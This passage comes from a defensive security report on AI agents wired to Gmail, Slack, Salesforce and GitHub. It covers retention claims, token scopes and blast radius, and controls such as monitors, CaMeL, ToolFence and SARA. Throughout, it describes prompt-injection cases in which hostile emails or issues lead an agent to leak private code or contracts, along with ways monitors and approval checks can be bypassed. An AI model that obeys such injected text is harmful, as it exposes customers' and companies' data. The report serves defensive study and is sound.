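Microsoft's *Reference data flows and threat models for security evaluations* uses an example close to the support agent's task, in which a user asks an agent to summarise emails. A component called the orchestrator matches the request to a suitable response, in several rounds if necessary, and calls tools to retrieve the emails as "grounding data". Microsoft treats each step as a possible security boundary. Its written list of parts to cover includes client interfaces, orchestration services, language models, tool integrations and data sources, but not memory or logs, so a team that used only this list could miss the longest-lived copies in the example.

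Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* partly addresses this problem by telling teams to map how the system builds prompts and uses memory, as well as its tools, outside data and human approval points.

In Google's map, a perception component combines the user's request with the system's instructions, memory and outside information into one prompt. Memory is a separate component, and Google warns that malicious data stored there can cause lasting attacks and that poor isolation can expose one user's data to another. The map has no component for logs, although Google mentions them when describing the risk of disclosure and, elsewhere in the same guidance, recommends logging an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning. A team that follows this guidance should add the log to its own diagram as a store.

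Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed boundaries. They drew the data flows of OpenClaw, a popular local agent, and found three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it contacts outside systems. At each one, they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component connected the two. They used the answers to derive five boundaries, each with a yes-or-no question. The right-hand column applies them to the support agent.

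| Boundary | Question | Where it applies in the 40-second task |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | May this text go among trusted instructions? | The email enters the context window, and the note enters memory |
| Before execution | May this value go to a program that will run it? | The harness uses the name of the email's attachment in a command |
| Before a resource | Does the action stay within its sandbox, folder and size limit? | The agent saves the attachment |
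| Before output | Is this web address, log line or error message safe to send? | The harness writes to the trace log and contacts Slack |
| Before a request | May this caller use this function? | The employee starts the task |

These questions cover two copies that Microsoft's list omits, the memory entry and the log line. They were also somewhat useful for finding flaws. The researchers wrote rules for two code-scanning programs based on 229 published OpenClaw flaws, then tested them on 217 later ones. The share of flaws found rose from 21.7 to 66.8 percent with one program and from 13.8 to 75.1 percent with the other. In live code, however, the rules raised so many alarms that they needed a lot of manual sorting.

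The questions fit a SaaS agent less well. For a stranger's email, the answer to the first question is always no, yet the support agent has to read the email to do its job, so the company must rely on limiting what happens afterwards. The output question covers whether a message is safe to send, but not who belongs to the Slack channel or how long the log line will last. Adding recipients, lifetimes and deletion triggers to these boundaries would cover the support agent better than any of the three models alone.

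### What retention claims mean

Vendors often describe how they handle data in short phrases that sound alike but promise different things.

| Claim | What it means | What it leaves open | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not stored" | The vendor keeps no copy of some kind of data | Logs, metadata, summaries, and copies at other companies | Ask which data and which systems it covers, then test with a marked email |
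| "Not used for training" | Nobody uses the data to improve a model | Any amount of storage for other purposes | Read the contract, including the terms for feedback and product improvement |
| "Zero data retention" | The model provider deletes prompts and outputs once it has answered | The harness's traces, caches and memory, and records in other providers | Confirm that the agreement covers the account, model and features the agent uses |

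An app's listing in Slack's app directory shows how narrow "not stored" can be. The developer says it doesn't store message text, file contents or personal profile data. It also says that it deletes error logs after 30 days and keeps metadata and usage totals indefinitely, in a form that doesn't identify anyone. These statements are consistent, but a customer who read only the first might believe that the developer kept nothing. The listing also has a field for the retention settings of the language models the app uses, which is a useful place to start asking questions.

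To test such a claim, the company can email the support address a unique, harmless phrase, let the agent process the email, and search every system it can reach for the phrase, then search again after the promised deletion date. Finding the phrase disproves the claim, but not finding it is weaker evidence because the company can't search a vendor's backups, and a summary may keep the meaning without the phrase. For systems it can't search, the company has to rely on contracts and independent audits.

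A vendor that doesn't train on customer data may still store it. Microsoft states that it doesn't use prompts, responses or the customer data Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieves to train its foundation models. But it stores Copilot messages in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, where the customer's compliance staff can search them. Audit logs last up to 180 days on the standard plan and up to a year on the premium plan, and customers can extend that to ten years. Many companies need such records to meet legal duties. An employee who hears only that Microsoft doesn't train on the data might not expect an administrator to be able to read it.

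Outsiders can't reliably test whether a model was trained on particular text. A model sometimes repeats text from its training data, but one that doesn't repeat the marked phrase may still have been trained on it.

A promise of zero data retention covers the least, because it applies only to the model provider. In the invented example, it would remove the 30-day log but leave the trace log, the Slack post and the memory note unchanged. The company should check that the harness uses a key from the account the agreement covers, and ask about exceptions for legal orders, abuse investigations, uploaded files and cached prompts. Each exception that applies adds a store to the diagram, with its own lifetime.

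### What the platforms require

Google and Slack attach conditions to the data that connected applications receive, and the conditions affect several of the copies in the example.

| | Google Workspace | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | No fixed period, but developers must honour users' requests for deletion | Third-party apps may keep only the minimum they need, with stricter rules for search results |
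| Onward transfer | Only for a visible feature with the user's consent, for security, to obey the law, or in a sale of the business with explicit consent | Third-party apps need the customer's express authorisation to use and store data, and may not use it to benefit another organisation |
| Training | Only for the user's own personalised model | Third-party apps may not use the data to train large language models |
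| Diagram | The policy doesn't ask for one | Optional, but it speeds up Slack's security review |

Google's policy explicitly covers MCP servers and other developer tools that request Workspace data. Sending the customer's email to a model provider and posting a summary of it in Slack are both transfers. Both probably fit the exception for a visible feature, provided the user has consented. Developers must disclose how they use and share the data immediately before they ask for consent, and a privacy policy alone isn't enough. They must also encrypt stored data and protect the application against prompt injection.

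The policy also affects trace logs, because it bars people from reading users' data unless the user agrees to let them view specific messages, security or the law requires it, or the developer has aggregated and anonymised the data for internal use. Google counts investigating a bug or abuse as a security purpose. A developer may therefore open a trace to find out why the agent emailed a stranger, but not to look for ideas for new features. The recipients label should name the staff who can open the log, so that the company can check that they follow this rule.

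Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) announced limits on how third-party applications store, use and share data, effective immediately for new apps and on 30 June for existing ones. The National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) explains that the new terms banned bulk exports, persistent copies and long-term indexes, although many customers relied on outside applications that copied and indexed their Slack data. In October, Slack (2025) added wording on temporary caching and clarified that the section on its search interfaces applies only to third parties.

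Under Slack's terms in force since 10 October 2025, a third-party app may briefly process or cache search results when it needs them to operate or when the law requires it (Slack, 2025). It must delete them promptly afterwards and may not build an archive or an index. Slack's developer documentation is stricter: "You must not store or copy any of the data". The terms take precedence over conflicting documents, so temporary caching appears to be allowed.

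Kemple writes that customers who build applications for internal use face no restrictions on accessing their own Slack data. The same support agent could therefore fall under different rules depending on whether the company built it or bought it, so the diagram should record which.

Neither Slack's nor Microsoft's rules guarantee a good diagram. Slack says that a basic architecture diagram is "not necessary" for its security review, but that one showing servers, databases and outside services helps the review finish sooner. For marketplace apps, its *Submission guidelines and requirements* require a privacy policy that states how long the developer keeps data and mentions data the app receives but never uses. A developer can't write this policy accurately without knowing what ends up in the logs, so writing it takes much of the same work as drawing a labelled diagram. Microsoft more directly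 advises teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during design, but following this advice is optional.

For a vendor's agent, the Slack terms conflict with the trace log in the worked example. If the agent searched Slack during the task, a 90-day log of every step would keep the results long after the agent needed them. Recording only message identifiers might not solve the problem, because Slack's definition of API data includes metadata. The vendor may have to log the search but not its results, which would make a later prompt injection through Slack harder to investigate.

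## How is the blast radius recorded for each connected provider?

A team can record what each provider's credential allows, and then study the records together to work out how much harm the agent could do with access it isn't using at the time. A labelled data-flow diagram doesn't show this because it only traces where data goes during one task.

### Reach, remaining harm and completed harm

OpenAI defines three terms for this. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible once the company's enforced controls are applied. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

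OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Suppose an employee has to approve each reply before it goes out.

| Measure | For the agent that reads cases and drafts replies |
|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Every case its account can open, and every address a reply could go to |
| Effective blast radius | Exposure of those cases through logs, internal posts, or a reply that an employee approves by mistake |
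| Maximum completed effect | The agent reads sensitive cases it had no need to open, and their text ends up in its logs and with the model provider |

Approval limits what the agent can send, but OpenAI points out that it doesn't undo what the agent has already read or prevent disclosure through another permitted route. If the same agent could comment on public GitHub issues without approval, its maximum completed effect would be publishing a customer's case, even if the email rule were strict.

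Only enforced controls reduce the effective blast radius. Salesforce (2026) recommends annotating tools with hints, such as to ask the user before deleting a record, but warns that some agents may not enforce them. A team should therefore assume that the agent ignores these hints, as it may ignore a rule in its instructions.

### Eleven fields for each provider

OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory of their agents that lists each agent's owner, its business purpose, the data it can reach and the actions it can take. A provider record describes one connection in more detail. The table fills in eleven fields for the fictional company's support agent, assuming it uses each provider's own MCP server. The permissions follow the providers' documentation, but the accounts and owners are invented.

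| Field | Gmail | Slack | Salesforce | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity used | The support mailbox | The employee who signed in | The employee who signed in | An account created for the agent |
| Exact scopes | `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` | `search:read.public`, `search:read.private`, `channels:history`, `groups:history`, `chat:write` | `mcp_api`, `refresh_token` | `repo` |
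| Data readable | All mail in the mailbox | Public channels, and private channels the employee can open | Every record and field the employee can see | Every repository the account can open |
| Actions possible | Send, reply, forward, draft, label, move to trash | Post in any type of conversation | Read records, and change them if an active server has tools for it | Change code, comment, manage collaborators and webhooks |
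| Who can insert text | Anyone with an email address | Employees, and outsiders in shared channels | Customers, through cases and web forms | Anyone who can open an issue on a public repository |
| Ways out | Mail to any address | None intended | None intended | Public comments and public code |
| Secrets likely to be found | Emailed passwords, password-reset links | Keys pasted during an incident | Keys that customers paste into cases | Keys left in code |
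| Reversibility | Staff can restore mail from the trash but can't recall sent mail | Staff can delete a post, but people may have read it | Staff can restore a changed field if they know the old value | Staff can reverse a code change but can't retrieve copies of a public comment |
| Log source | Google's OAuth and audit logs | Slack's audit logs | Event log files, filtered for MCP traffic | The organisation's audit log |
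| Revocation step | Remove the app under the Google account's connections | An administrator removes the app | Revoke the token under OAuth Usage | Remove the app from the account's authorised apps |
| Owner | Support manager | IT administrator | Head of sales operations | Head of engineering |

The identity field should name the agent's own application as well as the account. Gmail's MCP server rejects requests from an employee-approved application unless the application is registered as an AI agent, according to Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server*. Salesforce recommends a separate registration for each MCP client. Separate registrations let an investigator distinguish the agent's requests from those of the employee's other software.

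Salesforce doesn't allow shared service accounts for its MCP servers, so that every action is tied to a named employee. But the default token lasts a year, so the agent could act under an employee's name months after that person last signed in. Salesforce's *Create an External Client App* explains how to shorten the token's lifetime to 30 days and how to end the agent's session when someone revokes the employee's session.

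The log field should record how soon entries become available. Salesforce's *Security Best Practices* describes log files that customers can download daily or retrieve with a program. A team that only downloads the daily file might not learn of an export until it has finished.

The owner needs the authority to act on the record. For Gmail, the support manager may depend on a Workspace administrator, since Google lets administrators control which applications can access the company's data. In that case, the record should name both people.

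The scopes and the possible actions need separate fields because the token sets some limits and the agent's software sets others. If the company removes the mail-sending tool, an injected agent can no longer call it, but someone who steals the token can still send mail without the tool if the token's scopes allow it. The effective blast radius can therefore be much larger for a stolen token than for a hijacked agent. OpenAI suggests starting a threat model with the tokens and asking which services would suffer if someone stole or misused each one.

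### Where scopes are broader than the task

The support agent needs to read mail and draft replies for an employee to check, but no general Gmail scope allows drafting without sending. Google describes `gmail.compose` as permission to "Manage drafts and send emails". Removing that scope alone wouldn't stop the agent from sending, because `gmail.modify` also allows it. Google's instructions include a fourth scope, `gmail.settings.basic`, which the agent needs only if it creates mail filters. The company should leave this scope out because an attacker could use it to add a filter that hides customers' complaints. The filter would keep working after the company revoked the token.

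Google's MCP server prompts the user to approve sensitive actions such as sending mail. But this check is part of the MCP server, so a thief could presumably avoid it by using the token to call the Gmail API directly. It would be safer to give the agent only `gmail.readonly`, so that neither it nor a thief could send mail with the token. The agent could then post its draft in Slack for an employee to copy into an email.

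A company can limit the agent to one mailbox by creating a separate support account and approving the connection from that account. Domain-wide delegation, by contrast, lets a service account act for users across the company. Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* warns that scopes don't restrict which users the service account can impersonate, and recommends OAuth consent where possible. Within one mailbox, no scope restricts access to a particular label or sender.

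Slack divides its reading scopes by type of conversation, with one for the history of public channels and another for private channels, but `chat:write` allows posting in all types. An agent with permission to post a summary in the support channel can therefore also message the chief executive, or post in any channel shared with a customer that the employee belongs to. In February, Slack (2026) replaced a single search scope with several narrower ones, so a company can now exclude private channels and direct messages from the agent's searches.

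The community project *Slack MCP Server* disables posting by default and can restrict it to listed channels. This gives the company the limit it wants on a prompt-injected agent, but the company has to trust another developer's software, and the list doesn't restrict a thief who uses the token outside the server.

Developers who copy sample code can also remove a limit without noticing. Slack's sample application for its MCP server sets approval of tool calls to "never" and leaves token rotation off. These settings may be convenient for a demonstration, but the support agent's developers should change both.

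In Salesforce, `mcp_api` is narrower than the older `api` scope, which gives access to all of the platform's APIs. The beta MCP servers required `api`, according to Salesforce's *Transition from Beta*, so a company that joined early should check that its application no longer requests it. `mcp_api` still doesn't limit the agent to particular records or actions. Those limits come from the permissions of the employee who signed in, so if that employee can edit every contract, the agent may be able to as well.

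Salesforce offers three narrower options: a read-only MCP server, queries that an administrator has written in advance, and custom tools with their own rules. A custom tool could tell the support agent whether a customer's contract includes priority help without revealing the price. However, administrators can't restrict an application to one MCP server. If another team activates a server that can change records, the support agent's token would presumably work there too, within the employee's permissions. The company could prevent this by having employees connect the agent from a second, read-only account.

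The mismatch is greatest at GitHub, where the support agent needs to read code and comment on issues. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes `repo` as full access to public and private repositories, including writing code, changing collaborators and managing webhooks, which send notices of events to another server. OAuth applications can't have read-only access to source code, according to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*. GitHub's instructions for its MCP server list `repo` under "Minimum scopes".

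A fine-grained personal access token fits the task much better. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that its owner can limit it to chosen repositories and specific permissions, such as reading code, and set an expiry date. The company can also require approval before the token works on its private resources. But every such token can read all public repositories on GitHub, so a hostile email could still direct the agent to a repository the attacker wrote.

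The company can also limit the tools available to the model. GitHub's server enables tools for repositories, issues and pull requests by default, but customers can select individual tools instead. Since January, GitHub (2026) has automatically hidden tools that the token has no permission to use. This helps little for a token with a scope as broad as `repo`, so the company should choose the tools itself.

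| Limit the company wants | Can the provider's token enforce it? | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| One mailbox | Yes with OAuth consent from that account, no with domain-wide delegation | None needed with OAuth consent |
| Drafts but no sending | No | Read-only access, with drafts kept outside Gmail |
| One Slack channel | No | A server that restricts posting to listed channels |
| One field of a Salesforce contract | No, but the employee's permissions can | A custom tool that returns only that field |
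| One private repository | Yes with a fine-grained token, no with the `repo` scope | None needed with a fine-grained token |
| Reading code without changing it | Yes with a fine-grained token, no with the `repo` scope | None needed with a fine-grained token |

### Why separate records understate the danger

Each record can look acceptable when its owner reviews it without the others. The head of sales operations sees that nothing can leave the company through Salesforce, and the head of engineering sees that the agent comments on public issues, which is part of its job. Neither record shows that the agent could read a contract in Salesforce and publish its price on GitHub.

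If a company keeps sales data in Salesforce and payroll in Workday, a thief with a sales login can't see anyone's pay. Okta points out that an agent connected to both applications removes that barrier. Okta sells software for controlling agents' access, but its point doesn't depend on its product. In EchoLeak, Copilot had permission for each step, and the harm came from combining them.

PromptArmor gives the example of an agent with two ordinary connectors. One reads internal articles in Confluence, a company wiki, and the other reads and answers customers' tickets in Zendesk. A customer submits a ticket with hidden instructions, and the agent copies a confidential article into its reply, using only read permission in Confluence.

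Stolen secrets can expose systems that have no record. In the Salesloft Drift theft, for example, the attackers searched stolen support cases for keys. The secrets field should therefore name the systems the secrets would open. Finding and replacing those secrets reduces the blast radius even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

Slack tells developers to think carefully before they connect other MCP servers alongside its own. OpenAI says companies should test combinations of tools as seriously as individual ones, especially where one tool reads sensitive data and another can send data out. The support agent's team could test this by adding a fake customer to Salesforce, sending the agent an email that asks it to publish that customer's details, and checking whether the details appear in a test repository on GitHub.

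These tests need repeating when a connection changes. An update may give a read-only connector a tool for writing, and OpenAI recommends blocking the new tool until its owner has reviewed it. The other providers' records also need reviewing, because if Slack gains a new way to send data out, Salesforce data could leave that way too.

### Counting the support agent's paths

Each new connection can add several paths, because the total is the number of options for each part of the lethal trifecta multiplied together. The support agent has three entry points (Gmail, Salesforce and GitHub), four providers with private data, and two exits (outbound mail and public GitHub comments), which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 paths.

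Only two of the 24 stay within one provider. One starts with a hostile email and sends other mail out through Gmail, and the other starts with a GitHub issue and publishes private code in a comment. The remaining 22 cross between providers, so reviewing each provider's record separately could miss them.

| Situation | Entry points | Providers with private data | Exits without approval | Paths that can finish without approval |
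|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent as connected | 3 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| The company removes outbound mail | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| It also requires approval for public GitHub comments | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both controls are in place, but the team has overlooked one exit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| No controls, and a fifth provider with an entry point, private data and an exit | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |

The path count is an illustration, not a probability or a published measure. It weights every path equally, although some are much easier to exploit and some expose much more sensitive data, so halving the number of paths doesn't necessarily halve the risk.

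The count does help compare controls. GitHub's (2025) lockdown mode for public repositories removes an entry point by preventing the agent from reading issues from anyone who lacks permission to change the repository's code. The support agent would then have two entry points and 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 paths. But it would also be unable to read most customer bug reports, and reading them is one of the reasons for connecting it to GitHub. Removing outbound mail eliminates more paths and is less disruptive, because an employee can still send the reply.

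Another GitHub feature makes a path less harmful without removing it. GitHub checks tool calls that involve public repositories and blocks those containing passwords or keys, although many users can override the block (GitHub, 2025). This could stop the agent from publishing a cloud password but not a contract price or private code, so the count stays at 24.

The zero in the table depends on the company closing every exit. Requiring approval for comments isn't enough if the agent can also add a file to a public repository or open a public pull request.

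Even if an agent has no way to send data outside the company, a prompt injection could make it cause harm internally, such as by posting the planned discount in a company-wide Slack channel or overwriting a Salesforce record.

Teams can also overlook exits, because many of them don't look like sending:

- Slack may fetch a link in the agent's post to build a preview.
- The employee's browser may load an image, as in EchoLeak.
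- A web search built into the AI application sends its query to another company. PromptArmor notes that such built-in features can supply an entry point and an exit before anyone adds a connector.
- If the company has set Salesforce to email customers when their case changes, an update to a case can carry data out.

Any one of these would restore 12 paths. The "ways out" field should therefore list everything that causes a request or message to leave the company, including features of the provider or the browser.

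### Ratings in words and in numbers

Many companies summarise a blast radius as low, medium or high. These labels are quick to assign and easy for a manager to understand, but they don't record which harm the rater had in mind. For example, Google puts permission to read Gmail message headers in its most restricted class of scopes, and permission to send mail in the class below. That order makes sense for protecting users' private data, but for the support agent, sending is more dangerous because stolen data can leave by email.

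PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) labels settings instead. For plugins, the "High Utility, High Risk" profile allows all of them, "Balanced" blocks those that can change data in outside services, and "Security-oriented" blocks every plugin. An administrator can apply these settings immediately, but two companies that both use "Balanced" can have very different blast radii because Copilot Cowork can access any file its user can open.

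Numerical scores make the rater's reasoning easier to check. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives example scores ranging from 1 for a simple content helper to 48 for an agent that can change access policies in a live system. Its method groups the scores into low, medium and high tiers, which determine how many controls a company should apply.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes a more detailed method, the AI Risk Quadrant. It scores an agent from 0 to 4 on six factors, multiplies each score by a weight, and converts the total to a blast radius between 1 and 10. Adversa AI's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Security Risks* applies the method to Copilot.

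| Factor | Weight | Copilot's score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| File access | 15% | 3 | 0.45 |
| Network access | 20% | 3 | 0.60 |
| Credential access | 15% | 3 | 0.45 |
| Autonomous action | 15% | 2 | 0.30 |
| Deployment access | 15% | 1 | 0.15 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.15 |

The blast radius is 2.15 ÷ 4 × 10, or 5.38, which Adversa AI classes as high. A reader who disagrees with one score can change it and recalculate, which wouldn't be possible if the record gave only the label "high".

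However, a weighted average can hide a single severe danger. An agent that scored 4 for credential access, meaning it can reach cloud credentials and browser profiles, and 0 for everything else would have a blast radius of only 1.5. Adversa AI classes that score as low, although one cloud credential might give access to a company's whole customer database.

The factors also suit coding agents better than agents that work in SaaS applications. None of them counts customer records or paths between providers. If the fictional company disconnected Salesforce, the support agent would lose access to every contract, but its score might not change, because it would still hold tokens for three other providers. Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* reports that tool execution alone explains 76 percent of the variation in blast radius among the agents it scored. So the score is probably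 better for identifying agents that can run commands than for ranking SaaS agents.

Adversa AI combines the blast radius (B) with scores for attack surface (A) and defence controls (D) in one headline number:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

Copilot has an attack surface of 5.72, a defence score of 5 and a headline score of 4.56. A higher headline score is supposed to mean lower risk, but the formula multiplies by the blast radius, so an agent that can do more damage scores better if nothing else changes. If Microsoft gave Copilot unrestricted command-line access without changing its defences, its code-execution score would rise to 4 and its blast radius to 6.88. Even if the tool-execution part of the attack surface also rose to 4, the headline score would improve to 5.76, moving Copilot from the medium-risk band to the low-risk band.

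Adversa AI intends the number to express how much capability a company can adopt when its defences match the exposure. It may be useful for that, but it is a poor measure of danger. Adversa AI also classifies Copilot's result of 4.56 inconsistently, as medium risk under its published bands but high risk on its product page.

These scores describe a product's default configuration. They don't improve when a customer narrows a scope or adds an approval step, so the fictional company can't use them to check whether its own controls have reduced the support agent's blast radius. Adversa AI produces them with an automated process that people review, and acknowledges that two raters may score the same agent differently.

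A company with many agents can reasonably use a score to decide which to review first. For each agent, it should then write down the worst effect the agent could bring about, in a sentence that someone can test. For the support agent as it was first connected, that sentence might be, "A stranger's email can make the agent publish private code or a customer's contract, and we can't retrieve the copies." OpenAI bases the severity of an incident on similar facts, including what changed, what remains active and whether other agents may be exposed.

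## Which controls outside the model limit the damage?

A control reliably reduces the effective blast radius only if it still works after an attacker has taken over the model. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* advises designers to assume that a prompt injection can achieve anything a user's request could. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an analysis from the security company Sophos, McKerchar compares this with how companies, about ten years ago, stopped expecting to block all malicious software and began limiting what it could do once running.

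The harness carries out the calls that the model proposes, so a company can put a monitor between the two. The monitor is an ordinary program that allows or refuses each call according to fixed rules. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* explains that training and detectors make the model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, whereas a monitor limits what the model can do if it follows them. The monitor's protection depends on whether its rules and code are correct.

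### Rules for tools and their arguments

The simplest monitor has a list of permitted tools for each task. If an employee asks the support agent to check a reported fault and reply, the list might include tools for searching mail, code and issues, and for sending mail. The monitor would block a call to delete a Salesforce record, whatever led the model to propose it. But like a gateway that checks only tool names, it would let the agent send mail to an attacker.

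A stricter monitor also checks the arguments of each call, such as the recipient. A careless check might accept a recipient field because it contains the customer's address, even if it also contains the attacker's. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a list of allowed tools let through 27 of 33 attack variants, simple argument checks let through 18, and more careful checks let through 6. A monitor that permitted only what the current task needed, and also stopped confidential data from leaving, let through one.

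Somebody has to write these rules for each task. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, a defence first published in September, automate most of this work:

1. Before the task starts, a language model that sees only the user's request and reviewed tool definitions writes a list of permissions.
2. Each permission names a tool, how often the agent may use it, and where each sensitive argument must come from. The source can be the request itself or a particular field in another tool's result.
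3. A fixed program compares every proposed call with the permissions.
4. If a call needs a permission that isn't on the list, a separate model decides whether the user's request justifies adding it.

For example, a user might ask an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. If another message supplies a different account, the tool and the amount are still correct, but the recipient doesn't come from the bill, so the program refuses the payment.

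When Li and colleagues removed the checks on argument sources, the attack success rate in one test rose from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. Removing the option to add permissions hardly affected security, but it cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 percent. The fixed program is predictable, but it enforces permissions that language models write and extend, so a mistake by either model can still let an attack through.

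### CaMeL and the tracking of data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in 2025, started a line of work that follows data through the whole task. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how it builds on Willison's earlier Dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work and never sees outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can still make the quarantined model return the wrong email address, and the plan then sends a document to that address.

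CaMeL fixes this weakness by checking where each value came from. Suppose a user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder.

1. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program with three steps: fetch the email, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
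3. The quarantined model extracts an address, which inherits the tag.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the recipient against the company's or user's policy. It sends the reminder if the address is already trusted, and otherwise asks the user.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places CaMeL in the tradition of information-flow control, which goes back to work by Denning in 1976. Microsoft's FIDES, in the same tradition, automatically labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. A team can also work out such labels by hand on a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers public GitHub issues. A hostile issue gets the agent to read a file of secrets and try to post them in a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but then treats its context as private, which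 blocks the comment because the comment tool accepts only public data.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (August 2026) introduces SARA, which separates what suggested an action from what authorises it. A language model reads each tool result in isolation and records any action the text suggests, along with the values it supplies. Before a later call takes effect, SARA checks whether the user's request permits it and whether each argument comes from the request or from an earlier authorised step. SARA treats an address in an email signature as ordinary data, but if the email contains an instruction to forward a report to that address, it treats the address as suspect, even if a later search returns it again.

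These methods don't ban outside data, because agents often need it. When researchers removed SARA's record of authorised steps, the agent could no longer justify using file names and order numbers it had looked up, and task completion under attack fell from 63 to 53 percent in one test.

### One hostile email

A company can also have an employee approve certain calls before the harness runs them.

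In the earlier example, a stranger emails about a login fault, and the employee asks the agent only to check whether the fault is a known bug and to reply. The table shows how each control would handle four instructions the email could contain, assuming the model fully obeys them.

| What the email tells the agent to do | List of tools | Argument checks | Data tracking | Employee's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
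| Publish private code in a GitHub comment | Stops it, because the task doesn't include commenting | Stop it, because no permission covers a comment | Stops it, because the code is private | Stops it if the employee notices |
| Email the code to a second address | Fails, because the task includes sending mail | Stop it, because the reply must go to the sender | Stops it, because outsiders may not read the code | Stops it if the employee checks the address |
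| Include the code in the reply to the stranger | Fails | Fail, because the recipient is correct | Stops it, because the stranger may not read the code | Stops it if the employee reads the whole reply |
| Promise the stranger a refund in the reply | Fails | Fail | Fails, because the reply contains nothing private | Stops it if the employee knows that no refund is due |

To stop the refund promise, data tracking would have to block every reply the stranger's email might have influenced, so the agent could not answer customers at all.

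Tracking also depends on complete labels. Microsoft's framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so if a developer forgets to label the code search tool, the agent could put private code in its reply. Labels can also be wrong. GitHub's MCP server marks issues from private repositories as trusted, although an employee may have pasted a customer's message into one.

Labels can also be too strict. If the agent reads private code to identify the bug, everything it writes afterwards may count as private, including a harmless sentence confirming that the fault is known. The company could avoid this with a search tool that returns only the number of a matching public issue. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general solution, in which the agent inspects suspect data in a temporary branch of the task. Only a result in a restricted format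 returns to the main task, which keeps its original labels. In the paper's tests, agents completed 64 to 91 percent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

### How much the defences stopped, and what they cost

Three sets of experiments from 2026 tested such controls with real models. Each cell gives the result without the defence, then with it.

| Defence | Test | Model | Attacks that succeed | Honest tasks completed |
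|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ToolFence | MCPTox (tool poisoning) | Qwen3-max | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | Qwen3-max | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |
| SARA | AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 0.06% | 72.5% → 66.7% |
| SARA | AgentDyn (tasks that change as the agent learns more) | GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% → 0.2% | 65.0% → 56.0% |
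| Task-bound monitor from *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* | 13 tasks written for the study | Qwen2.5-7B | 86% → 8% | 99% → 99% |

The controls greatly reduced successful attacks, and most of them made the agent only slightly less useful on predictable tasks. Usefulness fell more when the agent had to work out what to do along the way. With Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDyn, SARA reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 51.5 to 38.3 percent.

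ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, where the attacker spreads instructions over several records. Each step can then look necessary for the task, and the model that reviews missing permissions may approve too much. A support agent that reads a long case history with entries from several people could face the same problem.

It is also unclear whether the monitor is the better defence. It let 8 percent of attacks through on Qwen2.5-7B, while a detector combined with spotlighting stopped them all. But the attacks were fixed texts that didn't adapt to the detector, and on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B the combination let 10 percent through, compared with 1 percent for the monitor.

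CaMeL provides strong protection, but researchers disagree about how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* reports the CaMeL developers' own result, which is much better than later results on the same benchmark.

| Who tested CaMeL on AgentDojo | Model | Honest tasks without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developers | Not given in the later report | 84% | 77% |
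| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% | 40.9% |
| *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 71.7% |

Developers of rival defences ran the later tests, so they had a reason to show CaMeL's weaknesses. Still, the wide gap between the two models in the August study suggests that the loss depends heavily on the model. One likely reason is that the model must write a correct program before seeing any of the data.

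These controls also differ in the delay and expense they add. Li and colleagues measured 6.3 seconds per task for an undefended agent, 10.3 for ToolFence and 81.7 for CaMeL. SARA roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process, and on AgentDyn it needed more input than CaMeL. The ranking therefore depends on whether a company cares more about delay or about the model provider's bill.

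None of these experiments used an attacker who adjusted the text after seeing how the defence reacted. The AgentLAB attacks came closest, because another system had refined them in advance, but they stayed fixed during the test. Most of the models were also small or at least a generation behind the best ones. The near-zero rates are therefore good evidence that the defences stop known attacks, but weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker.

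### A fully compromised model

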